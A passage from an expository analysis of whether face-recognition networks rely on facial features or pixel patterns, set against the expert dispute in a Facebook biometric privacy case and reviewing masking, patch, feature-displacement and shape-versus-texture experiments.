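When a network has only eight weights, anyone can see the difference by opening the file, but real networks have millions. In the face network that Ozturk and colleagues described, the last layer alone has about 12.8 million, although a programmer can define such a layer in a single line of code. Reading those weights one by one wouldn't help much, because the meaning of each value entering the layer depends on the weights in all the earlier layers.

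The code and the weights together determine every output, but to learn whether the network relies on facial features or pixel patterns, someone has to run it on suitable photographs and compare the results. Donato's order mentions Hashmi's examination of the source code but not the weights, so it is unclear whether either expert had access to them.

### What the code does settle

Code is good evidence of what the software does to a photograph before the network receives it, and it sometimes proves that the network can't use a particular feature. If the crop cuts off the ears, the network can't respond to their shape. If the software converts the photograph to shades of grey, the network can't use eye colour directly, though it might use a substitute such as how dark the iris looks. These negative conclusions are the most secure that a code reader can reach about facial features, because they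 hold for any set of weights.

The code also specifies the layers and their receptive fields, and therefore which pixels can affect a given value. If the files include the training program, they show what the training rewarded. Knowing that a network was trained only to tell people apart doesn't settle whether it relies on facial features. If the programmers had also trained it to predict the positions of the eyes and mouth, and it did so accurately, its activations would have to contain that information. An expert could then say with some confidence that these positions can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses them to compare faces.

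Source code can also settle what data a company stores, since a program saves data only if its code includes an instruction to do so. Facebook distinguished between a face signature, which represents the face in one photograph and which the software soon discards, and a template, a string of numbers that the software keeps and associates with a user. By its account, it created templates only for users who had been tagged in at least one photograph or, in some cases, had a recognisable profile photo. These users also had to have left the tagging feature on and to meet other conditions, such as not being minors. An independent programmer with access to the code could check most of this without knowing anything about the weights.

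The company's records, rather than its code, can show whether the software processed a particular photograph. In a related case, Facebook engineer Omry Yadan looked up a photograph that the plaintiff, Frederick Gullen, had submitted. It came from an organisation's Facebook page, where Facebook didn't apply face recognition, and Yadan reported that the software had detected no faces in it and performed none of the recognition steps.

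Source code also covers only one version of the software. Facebook licensed its first recognition software from Face.com in 2010, bought that company in 2012, and published *DeepFace* in 2014. The users' lawyers wanted the class to cover photographs uploaded since June 2011. Turk's statement about trial-and-error training concerned the "current technology", at least as Donato quoted it. Even a perfect account of the 2017 code might therefore be wrong for some of the earlier photographs. Retraining can also change what a network responds to without changing any code.

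### What the experts knew

Hashmi could know that the software located the eyes because he had read the code that did it. He would have needed results from the network itself, or at least from very similar networks, to know that it responded to the shape of the nose. Turk would have needed such results even more, because he denied that the network analysed any feature a human would notice.

General experience with similar systems is still evidence. If researchers had tested twenty face networks and all responded to the distance between the eyes, a twenty-first with similar design and training would probably do so too. But an expert who reasons this way should be able to name the experiments and explain why the networks are similar enough. Otherwise a court can't tell whether the opinion rests on measurements or on a familiar way of describing neural networks. Two specialists read the same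 code and reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that their general knowledge was not enough to answer the question, or that they meant different things by "facial feature".

Donato mentioned no experiment by either expert, such as altering a face and measuring how its signature changed. But in his order he cited only enough of the parties' several hundred pages of exhibits to show that there was a dispute for a jury.

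The public can't read the expert reports in the court files, though they are the most likely place to find tests. Facebook served Turk's report on 22 December 2017 and attached it to its brief the following month, but the public version is a single placeholder page. The public parts of the brief don't describe any test by him.

A report by Hashmi came before the same judge in a related case. In the *Order re Motions to Seal* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, March 2022), Donato allowed Facebook to keep the report secret because it analysed the source code in detail and quoted from it. He rejected most of Facebook's other requests for secrecy, partly because the company had announced that it would suspend the system. Either report may contain an experiment that the public has never seen. But the lawyers would probably have cited a clear test result, so its absence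 from the order is slight evidence that there wasn't one.

Facebook's engineers could not fill this gap with what they knew from building the software. Yadan had helped to integrate the recognition software into Facebook's systems and described its four steps in a sworn declaration. In a deposition, he said that he knew how the detection step worked only at a high level and had not written it. Even an engineer who had written all the code would not necessarily know what the network had learned from the training photographs.

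The two opinions imply different test results. If Hashmi was right that the signature represents the nose and mouth, changing their shape should change the signature more than an equally large pixel change that doesn't alter them, whereas if Turk was right, it should not. Without such a test, a jury would have had to decide which expert sounded more convincing, even though neither side seriously disputed the text of the code.

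## Hiding parts of the face, or showing only one part

A simple way to test the experts' claims would have been to cover part of a face and see whether the software still recognised it. Researchers call this ablation of the input. A necessity test hides one part, such as the mouth, and measures how much worse recognition gets. A sufficiency test hides everything except that part and measures how well recognition still works.

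### When one part can replace another

Suppose a network compares the eyes in two photographs, compares the mouths separately, and uses the higher result as its similarity score. It accepts a pair if the score is above 0.5. For one pair of photographs of the same person, the eyes and the mouths each score 0.8 when visible and 0 when hidden. The table also shows a second network, which averages the two results.

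| What the network sees | Score if it takes the higher result | Score if it takes the average |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes and mouth | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the eyes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Only the mouth | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The first network uses only the eyes and the mouth, but hiding either one alone changes nothing. Someone who hid one part at a time might therefore conclude that the network ignores both. The two parts are redundant, meaning that the network can use either one without the other. To discover this, an experimenter has to show each part alone or hide both together. Testing every combination of hidden and visible parts is feasible with four features, which have only 16 combinations, but not with a grid of 49 patches, which has more than 500 trillion.

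In the second network, each part is necessary but not sufficient. If its threshold were 0.3 instead of 0.5, hiding either part would halve the score without changing the decision. Experiments that report only whether decisions were right can therefore miss a large effect on the similarity score.

### Masking the eyebrows, eyes, mouth and nose

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, tested whether a network needs four easily named features to recognize faces. They assembled three sets of about 52,000 photographs, each set showing 512 people, half of them women. For each set, they trained a 101-layer ResNet on 36,400 unaltered pictures and tested it on the other 15,600. The network picked which of the 512 people a picture showed, rather than comparing embeddings, so guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. On unaltered test pictures, it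 was right 86.5% of the time, averaged over the three sets.

The team then used software to locate the features in the test pictures and set the pixels in a rectangle around one feature to zero. The rectangle covered 800 of the crop's 12,544 pixels for the eyes, mouth or nose, and 400 for the eyebrows. As a control, they placed masks of the same sizes and shapes at random positions.

| Hidden part | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Remaining accuracy |
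|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 43.0 | 43.5% |
| Eyes | 30.1 | 56.4% |
| Mouth | 20.3 | 66.2% |
| Nose | 14.5 | 72.0% |
| Random position | 6.0 | 80.5% |

The published table lists the falls in accuracy beside the original accuracy, so they are easy to misread as the accuracies that remained. Zhang and colleagues wrote that accuracy was lowest without the eyebrows, which only makes sense if 43.0 is a fall. The 0.2% in the table's "Random" column is the accuracy of an untrained network and is unrelated to the random masks.

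Every feature mattered more than a random position, but the random masks were a weak control because many of them must have landed on hair, background or the edge of the face, while the feature masks always covered the middle. The difference between 14.5 and 6.0 points might therefore show that the nose matters, or only that the centre of the picture does. Masks on the cheeks or between the features would have been a better comparison.

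Zhang and colleagues also hid the features in pairs:

| Hidden pair | Fall when both are hidden | Sum of the two separate falls |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows and mouth | 68.9 | 63.3 |
| Eyes and mouth | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| Eyebrows and nose | 60.5 | 57.5 |
| Eyebrows and eyes | 54.5 | 73.1 |
| Eyes and nose | 45.2 | 44.6 |
| Mouth and nose | 34.3 | 34.8 |

They concluded that the network processes faces holistically, rather than feature by feature, because hiding two features usually reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the separate losses. They argued that the effects of independent features would add up, since the network's last layer only computes weighted sums. This is true of the scores the network gives each person, but not of accuracy. Suppose the right person leads the runner-up by 10 points and each mask reduces the lead by 6. The network then makes a mistake only when both masks are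 applied, even though their effects on the score add up exactly. Redundancy could also produce this pattern, so the results for pairs don't show which explanation is correct.

The way errors are counted also explains the exception. If the network misidentifies a picture with only the eyes hidden, and also with only the eyebrows hidden, that picture counts as at most one error when both are hidden. Zhang and colleagues found that 79.1% of the pictures misidentified without eyes were also misidentified without eyebrows.

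Hiding all four features reduced accuracy to about 9%, even though the masks covered at most 22% of the crop. This network therefore recognised people poorly from skin, hair and outline alone. It still did much better than guessing, so the rest of the picture contains some information about identity.

This network is much weaker than current ones. On LFW, its three versions scored between 94% and 96%, getting roughly 250 to 350 of 6,000 pairs wrong, compared with about ten for the best ArcFace network of 2018. The ArcFace network was trained on about 160 times as many pictures and people. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two other network designs and two other training losses, and the eyebrows remained the most important feature. But a network trained on only 512 people may not have learned the same backup cues as one trained on 85,000.

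### Newer experiments give a different order

In *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, Santos, Santiago and Marques (May 2026) covered the eyes, nose or mouth in celebrity photographs and compared the embeddings with those of the uncovered originals. Covering the eyes lowered the similarity most, followed by the nose and then the mouth. They enlarged only the rectangle over the eyes, to allow for turned heads, so its size may explain part of the effect. They did not test the eyebrows separately, and the enlarged rectangle may well have covered some of them.

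In *VOIDFace*, Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025) ran both tests on an unusual system that never receives a whole face. It cuts out six patches (two eyebrows, two eyes, the nose and the mouth), resizes them to the same size, and feeds each to its own small network. A final layer combines the six outputs into one embedding. When the team blanked every patch but one, the nose gave the best accuracy. When they blanked only one patch, accuracy dropped significantly without the nose and slightly without the mouth or an eyebrow, but typically didn't drop without an eye.

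The nose thus ranked last in Zhang and colleagues' results and first in Muhammed and colleagues'. Part of the disagreement may come from how they hid the eyes. Zhang and colleagues covered both, but Muhammed and colleagues blanked one at a time, and the other eye probably contains much of the same information. Because of this redundancy, as in the example with eyes and mouth, a network could use the eyes even if hiding one changes nothing.

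Other experiments suggest that networks rely on much of the face. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, tested nine publicly available networks on photographs of 1,000 people. Unaltered genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) had an average similarity of between 0.46 and 0.48. The researchers then blackened the pixels that a heat-map method had ranked as most relevant. Blackening the top 1% lowered the similarity of genuine pairs by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random pixels. Blackening the top 10% lowered it by 0.337, which still left it above zero. The most relevant pixels were concentrated near the centre of the face but extended beyond the outlines of the eyes and nose.

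The ranking of the four features varies so much between experiments that someone could support almost any order by choosing the right experiment. The finding that the middle of the face matters more than the edges is much more consistent, and it also holds in a sufficiency test with stronger networks.

### Recognising people from one patch

Ozturk and colleagues trained separate 100-layer networks on small pieces of the aligned crop, one network per position, except that mirrored left and right positions shared a network. They measured accuracy on seven sets of pairs: LFW, CFP-FP, CPLFW, AgeDB, CALFW, Eclipse (varied lighting), and Hadrian (varied facial hair).

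The table lists some of the patches. The descriptions of what they show assume the customary alignment template and are approximate.

| Patch | Share of the crop | Accuracy on LFW | Average over seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crop | 100% | 99.82% | 95.09% |
| Centre, with both eyes and the nose | 25% | 99.72% | 94.41% |
| Nose | 6.25% | 98.40% | 89.08% |
| Eye and side of the nose | 6.25% | 98.60% | 87.97% |
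| Mouth and chin | 6.25% | 95.52% | 82.50% |
| Forehead | 6.25% | 89.43% | 68.74% |
| Upper corner | 6.25% | 82.45% | 61.34% |

Face recognition is almost as accurate from the central quarter of the image as from the whole crop. On LFW, the central patch leads to about 17 errors in 6,000 pairs, compared with 11 for the whole crop. The difference is larger on CPLFW, where poses vary. Accuracy there is 92.48% with the patch and 94.50% with the whole crop.

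The mouth, the jaw and the outline of the face are therefore not needed for accurate recognition. Recognition may still depend on facial features, because the central patch contains both eyes, the nose and the distances between them. The small nose patch is more informative because it can't show how far apart the eyes are, yet it still gives 98.40% on LFW.

Even the upper corner, which mostly shows hair or background, gives 82.45% accuracy on LFW, where guessing would give 50%. Hairstyles probably help, and similar backgrounds in photographs from the same event might too. On Eclipse, the same corner gives 50.02%, so what the network learned from it doesn't help there.

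The Hadrian pairs, which often differ in beards and moustaches, show that a visible part of the face can make recognition worse. Showing only a quarter of the crop gives 93.72% accuracy when the patch is at the top centre and 88.17% when it is at the bottom centre, whereas on most of the other sets the lower half does better. The central patch gives 94.45%, more than the 93.70% from the whole crop. The simplest explanation is that the network trained on whole faces uses the beard area even when this misleads it. If so, hiding that area would improve its accuracy, and an experimenter who looked only for falls in accuracy would miss that the network uses it.

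These figures measure how much identity information a patch contains for a network trained on that patch. Masking parts of the face for an already trained network measures something else, because a network trained on whole faces may use the central patch differently or depend on something outside it.

### A face score made of patch scores

Ozturk and colleagues also built RRFNet, a network that processes every patch separately. The version with the smaller patches divides the crop into 33 overlapping squares of 28 × 28 pixels and uses the same weights to compute a list of 512 numbers for each. It then averages the 33 lists to produce the embedding of the face.

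Comparing two averages is equivalent to comparing every patch of one face with every patch of the other. If *f* stands for a patch's list of numbers, and *i* and *j* run over all the patches, the cosine similarity of faces *A* and *B* is

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j f_i^A \cdot f_j^B}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j f_i^A \cdot f_j^A}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j f_i^B \cdot f_j^B}}$$

The numerator is the sum of 33 × 33 = 1,089 products, one for each pair of patches. Both averages divide by the number of patches in the numerator and the denominator, so that number cancels.

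For example, suppose each face had two patches of two numbers each. Face *A* has (2, 0) for its upper patch and (0, 2) for its lower one, and face *B* has (0, 2) for its upper patch and (2, 0) for its lower one. The four products in the numerator are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which sum to 8. Each square root in the denominator is √8, so the similarity is 8/8 = 1. The network would treat the two faces as identical, even though their upper and lower patches are swapped.

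With patches of 56 × 56 pixels, RRFNet averaged 95.69% at best, compared with 95.09% for an ordinary ArcFace network that the team trained on the same data. About two thirds of this gain comes from Hadrian, where accuracy rose from 93.70% to 96.52%. On four of the other six sets, the gain was less than 0.2 points. The version with the small patches reached 95.20%. Restricting the network to patches evidently did not reduce its accuracy on these tests.

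A network can therefore recognise faces accurately without processing the whole arrangement of features at once. The design of *VOIDFace* also suggests this, since it cuts out the features and resizes them before any network processes them. Muhammed and colleagues reported that it performed better than an ordinary ArcFace network of similar size trained on the same pictures.

RRFNet can't compare the two eyes directly, but its output could still depend on the distance between them. Because the faces are aligned, the left eye's position within its patch shows whether it sits further out than usual. If the network outputs a higher number when the left eye is further left, and also when the right eye is further right, the average rises with the distance between the eyes.

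Ozturk and colleagues showed that the task doesn't require the full arrangement. This counts against any claim that accurate software must measure the geometry of the whole face, although an ordinary network may still use that geometry.

### Whether the mask itself does the damage

Most face networks are trained on few images with black rectangles, so an error on a masked face may come from the unfamiliar rectangle rather than the missing feature. This is the main objection to necessity tests, and it applies equally to the deletion and insertion scores that researchers use to grade heat maps.

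The eight-pixel program from the discussion of source code shows how this can happen. One set of weights multiplied the fourth pixel by 10 and the fifth by −10, so a natural difference of 3 grey levels moved the output by 30. Suppose the fifth pixel has the usual skin value of 100. If an experimenter hides the fourth pixel by setting it to zero, the output becomes 0 − 1,000 = −1,000. If the experimenter sets it to 100 instead, the output is 0. Both methods remove the same information, but the black pixel has an effect that no real face would have.

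Zhang and colleagues also tried blurring the features, at four strengths, instead of blackening them. Even at the strongest level, blurring the eyebrows did less harm than blurring any other feature, although blackening the eyebrows did more harm than blackening any other feature. The team suggested that the network depends on the eyebrows' presence and rough position, but not on their details. That is possible, because a blurred eyebrow still leaves a dark smear. But the black rectangle may also have disturbed the network, perhaps by changing how it processed the eyes just below. In that case, the 43-point figure would greatly overstate the importance of eyebrows.

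Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that black pixels lowered similarity most for East Asian and white people, even when the pixels were in random positions. They suggested that this might be due to biases in the networks or to black contrasting more with lighter skin. If contrast is part of the reason, the test partly measures the effect of the mask's colour.

#### Random masks of equal size

Masking random positions is a necessary control because it shows how much damage a rectangle does in general. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this control makes it unlikely that the rectangles alone caused the entire fall. But we can't subtract 6 points from 43 and attribute the other 37 to eyebrows, because a black rectangle may do more harm in the middle of the face, where the network is more sensitive to any change.

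#### Realistic filling-in

A better method is to replace the feature with something plausible. Santos and colleagues removed the eye area from photographs and had an image generator fill it in. The ArcFace similarity between the result and the original averaged 0.62 when the generator had no information about the person's identity, and 0.78 when it had the person's embedding.

The new pictures contain realistic eyes, so a black rectangle can't explain the fall in similarity from 1 to 0.62. The generator may have caused the fall by also altering the rest of the picture. Its results scored 0.55 on a scale of visible difference where 0 means identical, which is a lot for a change around the eyes. But a different generator's results scored only 0.04 and still had a similarity of just 0.63, so changes elsewhere are probably not the main reason for the fall.

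This is good evidence that the contents of the eye area affect the embedding. However, the experiment lacks a control in which the generator fills in an equally large piece of cheek or forehead. The method may also understate the importance of the eyes, since a generator can predict some of their properties from the rest of the face.

#### Real sunglasses and scarves

Photographs of people with covered faces avoid artificial edits. The AR collection contains about 4,000 photographs of 126 people, some of whom wear sunglasses or a scarf. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) used it to compare older and newer systems and found most of the networks "not severely affected". The better ones rejected about 1% of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that accepted about 0.1% of pairs showing different people. These networks evidently don't need any one of the covered areas,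 at least with so few people and controlled photographs.

Results are worse on everyday photographs. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) found that accuracy fell sharply when the nose and mouth, or the forehead, were hidden in at least one of the two photographs being compared. But such photographs may also differ in pose and quality, so the covering may not be the only cause.

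A real scarf adds its own colours and edges as well as hiding part of the face, so similar scarves might make two strangers' faces more similar in the network's output. *Occlusion Robust Face Recognition Based on Mask Learning with Pairwise Differential Siamese Network* (2019) similarly argues, about the AR pictures, that a system has to remove the values corrupted by the covering from the comparison. Sunglasses and scarves can therefore show that a network can recognise faces without a part, but a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. They also cover areas of different sizes, which makes it difficult to rank the features.

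#### Training with masks

If black rectangles and other coverings are a problem because they are unfamiliar, researchers can include them in the training pictures. *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021) suggests how much this matters. The team pasted sunglasses, scarves, hands, books, cups and other objects at random places on faces, and networks had to find a picture of the right person among more than a million others.

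A network trained only on clean pictures scored 73.6% on uncovered faces and 32.0% when objects covered them. A version trained with such objects, and with extra layers to suppress the corrupted values, scored 75.3% and 60.8%. Since the covered pictures still contained enough information for a score of 60.8%, most of the first network's drop of about 42 points came from its inability to cope with the objects rather than from missing information.

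This is the clearest evidence that the objection is right about networks trained on clean pictures. Training with masks has a serious drawback as a remedy, however, because it produces a different network. If the eyes are often covered during training, the network learns to rely more on other parts of the face. Zhang and colleagues also tried such training. Hiding the other features then had less effect, though eyebrows remained the most important. That supports their ranking for the retrained network but doesn't show how much of the original fall was due to the mask.

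The same drawback applies to networks trained on single patches. In a dispute about existing software, an expert would need to keep its weights fixed. The expert could replace the eyes in one photograph with realistic eyes that contain no information about the person, do the same to an equal area of cheek, and compare how much each change affects similarity. Repeating this for pairs of features would help reveal redundancy. A much larger effect from the eyes would show that the network relies on that area, but not which of its properties matters.

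## Changing the geometry, surface and fine detail of a face

Moving the mouth can help show which of its properties a network uses, whereas hiding it can't. Moving it up a few pixels leaves the lips unchanged and mainly alters the mouth's distances from other features, so a change in the embedding points to geometry. The picture also still looks like a face, which largely avoids the problem of black rectangles being unfamiliar to the network.

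Every edit still changes pixels, though, so an experimenter has to show that the kind of change matters and not only its size.

### Moving features or exchanging them

Strehle and colleagues compared embeddings with plain lists of pixel values. They used 48 photographs of women as targets and 96 others as donors, two for each target. In Photoshop, they moved each target's eyes closer together or further apart, and her mouth up or down. They also replaced the eyes, and separately the mouth, with those of each donor, blending the edges to hide differences in skin tone and lighting. This gave eight altered pictures of each target, 384 in all.

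The team then paired opposite versions of the same alteration, for example a woman with close-set eyes and the same woman with wide-set eyes. For each of the 192 pairs, they computed the two embeddings and subtracted their cosine similarity from 1. A result of zero would have meant the alteration made no difference to the network. They tested two networks with very different designs, trained on different collections of photographs.

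Both networks responded to every kind of alteration, but moving features changed the embedding more than exchanging them did. The effect sizes were 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are easy to misread, because they describe how consistent the difference was and not how large. They follow from

$$\eta^2 = \frac{F}{F + 47}$$

where *F* compares the average difference between moving and exchanging with how much that difference varies from face to face, and 47 is the number of faces minus one. For the first network *F* was 164.73, which gives 0.78. One can also work out from *F* that the average difference was about 1.9 times its standard deviation across faces, and about 2.1 times for the second network. Nearly all of the 48 faces must have shown the same pattern.

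Moving the mouth had a larger effect than moving the eyes, but exchanging the mouth had the same effect as exchanging the eyes. The two networks' results for individual pairs had a correlation of 0.92, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to one design.

Moving a feature also changed the pixels more than exchanging one, which might have explained the whole effect. To check, Strehle and colleagues computed the same dissimilarity from the pixel values. The difference between moving and exchanging was much less consistent in the pixels, with an effect size of about 0.1. The embeddings differed about as much as the pixels did when features were exchanged, but considerably more when they were moved. The team concluded that the networks amplify configuration, the spatial arrangement of the features, and leave information about the features themselves unchanged.

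The claim that the network amplifies one kind of change is more secure than the claim that it passes on the other, a new pair of eyes, unaltered. Pixel values are never negative, so two pictures can look quite different and still have a high cosine similarity, while the numbers in an embedding can have either sign. Equal cosine similarities for pixels and embeddings therefore don't show that the network left the change of eyes unaltered. But a difference of scale alone should have enlarged both kinds of change, and the network enlarged only one of them.

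The results for individual pairs support the same conclusion. The correlation between pixel difference and embedding difference was only about 0.3 for exchanged features and just under 0.2 for moved ones, so the amount of pixel change accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in either case. If the networks had responded only to the amount of pixel change, the pairs with the largest pixel differences would also have had the largest embedding differences.

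The embeddings of these two networks appear to reflect at least some differences a person would notice. The experimenters moved a feature only until they could just see the difference, and the embeddings changed too. It is less clear whether the networks respond to distance itself. A network that compares the appearance of fixed places in the crop would also respond when lips replace skin at one of those places. To distinguish these explanations, the team would have needed to repeat the shifts with paler lips or different lighting, and to make equally large pixel changes on a cheek.

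The experiment has other limits. All the photographs showed women from the front. The experimenters judged the shifts by eye rather than using a fixed amount, and the size of each exchange depended on how unusual the donor's eyes or mouth were. With smaller shifts or more unusual donors, exchanging features might have had a larger effect than shifting them, so the ranking of the two is less informative than the comparison with the pixels. The team also measured embeddings, not decisions, so the results don't show that moving a mouth by a just noticeable amount would make a system reject a genuine pair.

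### Separate controls for shape and surface

Software can change the shape of a computer-generated face by an exact amount without changing its colour, so researchers don't have to judge the alteration by eye. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a model that generates such faces to study whether networks and people rely on the same information when they judge faces.

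Their model came from three-dimensional scans of about 350 people. It represents the shape of a face by the positions of 4,735 points on its surface, and its texture by a coloured picture wrapped around that shape. Texture here means all the colouring of the surface, including the eyebrows and lips, and not just the fine grain of the skin. Each face is an average for its sex, age and ethnicity plus an individual deviation, so the researchers could change the age while keeping the deviation. They could also turn the head by exactly 30 degrees.

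Fourteen people from one institute at the University of Glasgow judged random faces from this model. In each trial they saw six faces, picked the one most like a particular colleague, and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. They did this 1,800 times for each of four colleagues.

The team also trained five networks on the same synthetic pictures of 2,004 people, including the four colleagues. All five shared the same convolutional design, but training rewarded a different result in each:

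| Network | What training rewarded |
|---|---|
| Triplet network | Embeddings of the same person close together, those of different people far apart |
| Identity classifier | Naming the right person out of 2,004 |
| Multiple classifier | Naming the person, and also sex, age, ethnicity, expression, viewing angle and lighting |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilding the input picture from a summary of 512 numbers |
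| View-invariant autoencoder | Rebuilding the face as seen from the front, whatever the angle of the input |

For each participant and colleague, the team predicted the ratings with a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's embedding. They fitted the weights on some trials and tested them on others. In a similar way, they predicted the ratings from the model's true shape values, from its true texture values, and from a simple reference method, essentially eigenfaces, that describes a picture by its 512 main patterns of pixel variation.

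To find out whether a network's prediction worked for the same reason as the shape values did, they measured redundancy, which is the information about a person's ratings that two predictions share. Suppose one prediction identifies the trials in which someone gave a high rating because of a broad jaw, and another identifies only those in which the reason was dark eyebrows. Both could be equally accurate and yet have little redundancy.

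The two autoencoders predicted people's ratings best, about as well as the true shape values did. The triplet network and the two classifiers did worse. The better a network predicted the ratings, the more redundant its predictions were with the shape values. The better networks therefore seem to have succeeded because their embeddings contained the shape information that people used. The texture values did not predict the ratings.

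The networks had the same design and used the same pictures, so they differed mainly in their training task. An autoencoder has to record a face's whole shape to rebuild it, whereas a network that only has to tell people apart can succeed with a few convenient differences. Daube and colleagues gave this explanation, and the results fit it fairly well, because the classifier with many tasks came closer to the autoencoders than the networks with simpler goals did. The comparison is weaker for the triplet network, because its embedding had only 64 numbers instead of 512.

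Commercial face recognition is much more like the triplet network and the identity classifier than like an autoencoder. This somewhat favours Turk, since training by identity alone produced embeddings that matched people's use of shape less closely. The researchers could still recover a good deal of the face's shape from those embeddings, but with larger errors.

The ratings experiment also shows only what information can be decoded from the embeddings. The team fitted new weights for each participant, so an embedding could score well if it contained the shape information, even if that information had little effect on how the network itself compared faces. The team could not predict the ratings directly from distances between embeddings, without fitted weights.

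The reference method came surprisingly close to the autoencoders. Someone who stopped there might have concluded that people judge faces by something like eigenfaces. So the team ran a harder test, in which they exaggerated or weakened whatever had mattered to the participants. For each point on the surface, they computed a new position

$$F = \alpha C\,G + (1 - \alpha C)\,P$$

where *G* is the point's position on the real colleague, *P* its position on the average face of the same sex, age and ethnicity, and *C* a value from 0 to 1 for how much the point had mattered. The strength α ranged from 0.33 to 1.67. If a colleague's nose stuck out 3 millimetres further than average and *C* was 1, the weakest version would stick out by 1 millimetre and the strongest by 5. They made a matching set that exaggerated only what had not mattered.

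Twelve other people then tried to name the colleagues from these faces, seen from the front, turned by 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80 years or changed to the opposite sex. The view-invariant autoencoder came closest to their success rates overall. The eigenface-like method did slightly better on the aged faces but failed on the turned ones, as expected of a method that depends on the positions of pixels.

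### When surface colour outweighs shape

An earlier study by the same laboratory found a network that hardly needed face shape to identify people. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) trained a ten-layer ResNet to identify 2,000 synthetic people, and it named the person correctly in over 99.9% of new pictures. For each of two of these people, they then made 10,000 pictures with random variation in the shape of the face and another 10,000 with random variation in its texture.

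To human observers, the pictures with altered shapes looked like slightly different people, while those with altered textures still looked like the same person. The network named the right person in all the pictures with altered shapes, but its accuracy dropped by about 55% when the texture varied. Xu and colleagues then raised the shape variation to five times the amount that normally distinguishes one person from another. The faces looked grotesque, but the network still gave the original name for 97% of one person's pictures and 94% of the other's.

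This fits Turk's position better than Hashmi's, but only partly. Changing the texture may alter the colour of the lips and eyebrows, which people notice, as well as patterns that have no name. The two kinds of variation also may not have changed the pixels by similar amounts.

The setting also made texture unusually useful. Make-up, suntans and changes of camera never altered a synthetic person's colouring, so the network could learn to identify people by it. The network had to assign every face to one of 2,000 identities, with no "none of these" option. It therefore matched even a grotesque face with a familiar complexion to someone, whereas a verification system with a strict threshold might have rejected it.

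Xu and colleagues also found that the score behind each answer varied with face shape, so the network used shape even though it did not need it. For one of the two people, the score varied mainly with the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Strehle and colleagues, who measured changes in the embedding but did not test whether a decision would change. Their networks had also learned from real photographs, in which a person's colouring varies with lighting and cameras. That variation should make geometry more useful to a network, although no experiment described here tested this by changing only the training pictures.

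### Texture bias in object networks

People sometimes cite research on objects as evidence that networks rely on texture in general. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues filled 40 object silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects and showed them to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. The network's first answer matched the shape for only 5 of the 40. Shape mattered more for man-made objects than for animals.

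In the same year, Geirhos and colleagues reported that such networks are strongly biased towards texture. They then randomly replaced the textures in the training pictures while keeping the shapes, and networks trained on these pictures relied more on shape, according to *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025). The bias therefore depends at least partly on the training pictures and isn't an inevitable result of using convolutional layers.

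Newer work has weakened the original finding. The standard test uses pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat covered in elephant skin, and counts how often the network names each. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people struggle with these pictures too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. With a clearer set of pictures, the scores rose to 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raises a network's shape score, although the object's shape stays the same. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the finding altogether.

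Even if the bias were certain, it would be risky to assume it holds for faces. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an elephant, but all faces have skin, with eyes and a mouth in roughly the same arrangement. Strehle and colleagues used this difference to explain their result. Small differences in spacing can help a network separate thousands of similar faces, but they would be useless or even harmful to a network that has to put all faces into one category.

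People also rely on texture. *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that texture seems to be the dominant cue when people recognise familiar faces, and that both shape and texture matter for unfamiliar ones. This is hard to reconcile with the Glasgow ratings, which texture failed to predict even though the participants knew the four colleagues. Perhaps the synthetic textures lacked whatever people recognise in a real complexion. Either way, an expert who proves that a network uses texture has not yet shown that it uses something people don't notice.

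### From a frontal photograph to a profile

The most literal version of the pixel claim is that a network compares the brightness and colour of two pictures position by position. Matching profile photographs to frontal ones is a good test of this, because alignment can't make the two line up.

To see what happens to the pixels, suppose a picture has two rows of five brightness values, one row at eye level and one at mouth level. Skin has the value 100. Ann has dark eyes (20) and pale lips (60), and Beth has paler eyes (60) and darker lips (30).

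| Picture | Eye row | Mouth row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann from the front | 100, 20, 100, 20, 100 | 100, 100, 60, 100, 100 |
| Ann from the side | 100, 100, 20, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 60, 100 |
| Beth from the front | 100, 60, 100, 60, 100 | 100, 100, 30, 100, 100 |

If we compare the ten pixel values directly, Ann's two pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.86, while the front views of Ann and Beth have a similarity of 0.97. Any threshold low enough to match Ann's two pictures would also match Ann with Beth.

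Now suppose a program finds the darkest value in each row and subtracts it from 100. The resulting embedding contains one number for the eyes and one for the lips. Ann's is (80, 40) in both pictures, so their similarity is 1. Beth's is (40, 70), and her similarity to Ann is

$$\frac{80 \times 40 + 40 \times 70}{\sqrt{80^2 + 40^2}\,\sqrt{40^2 + 70^2}} = \frac{6000}{89.4 \times 80.6} \approx 0.83$$

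This program's only input is pixels, but it recognises Ann from the side because its output doesn't depend on where the dark pixels are.

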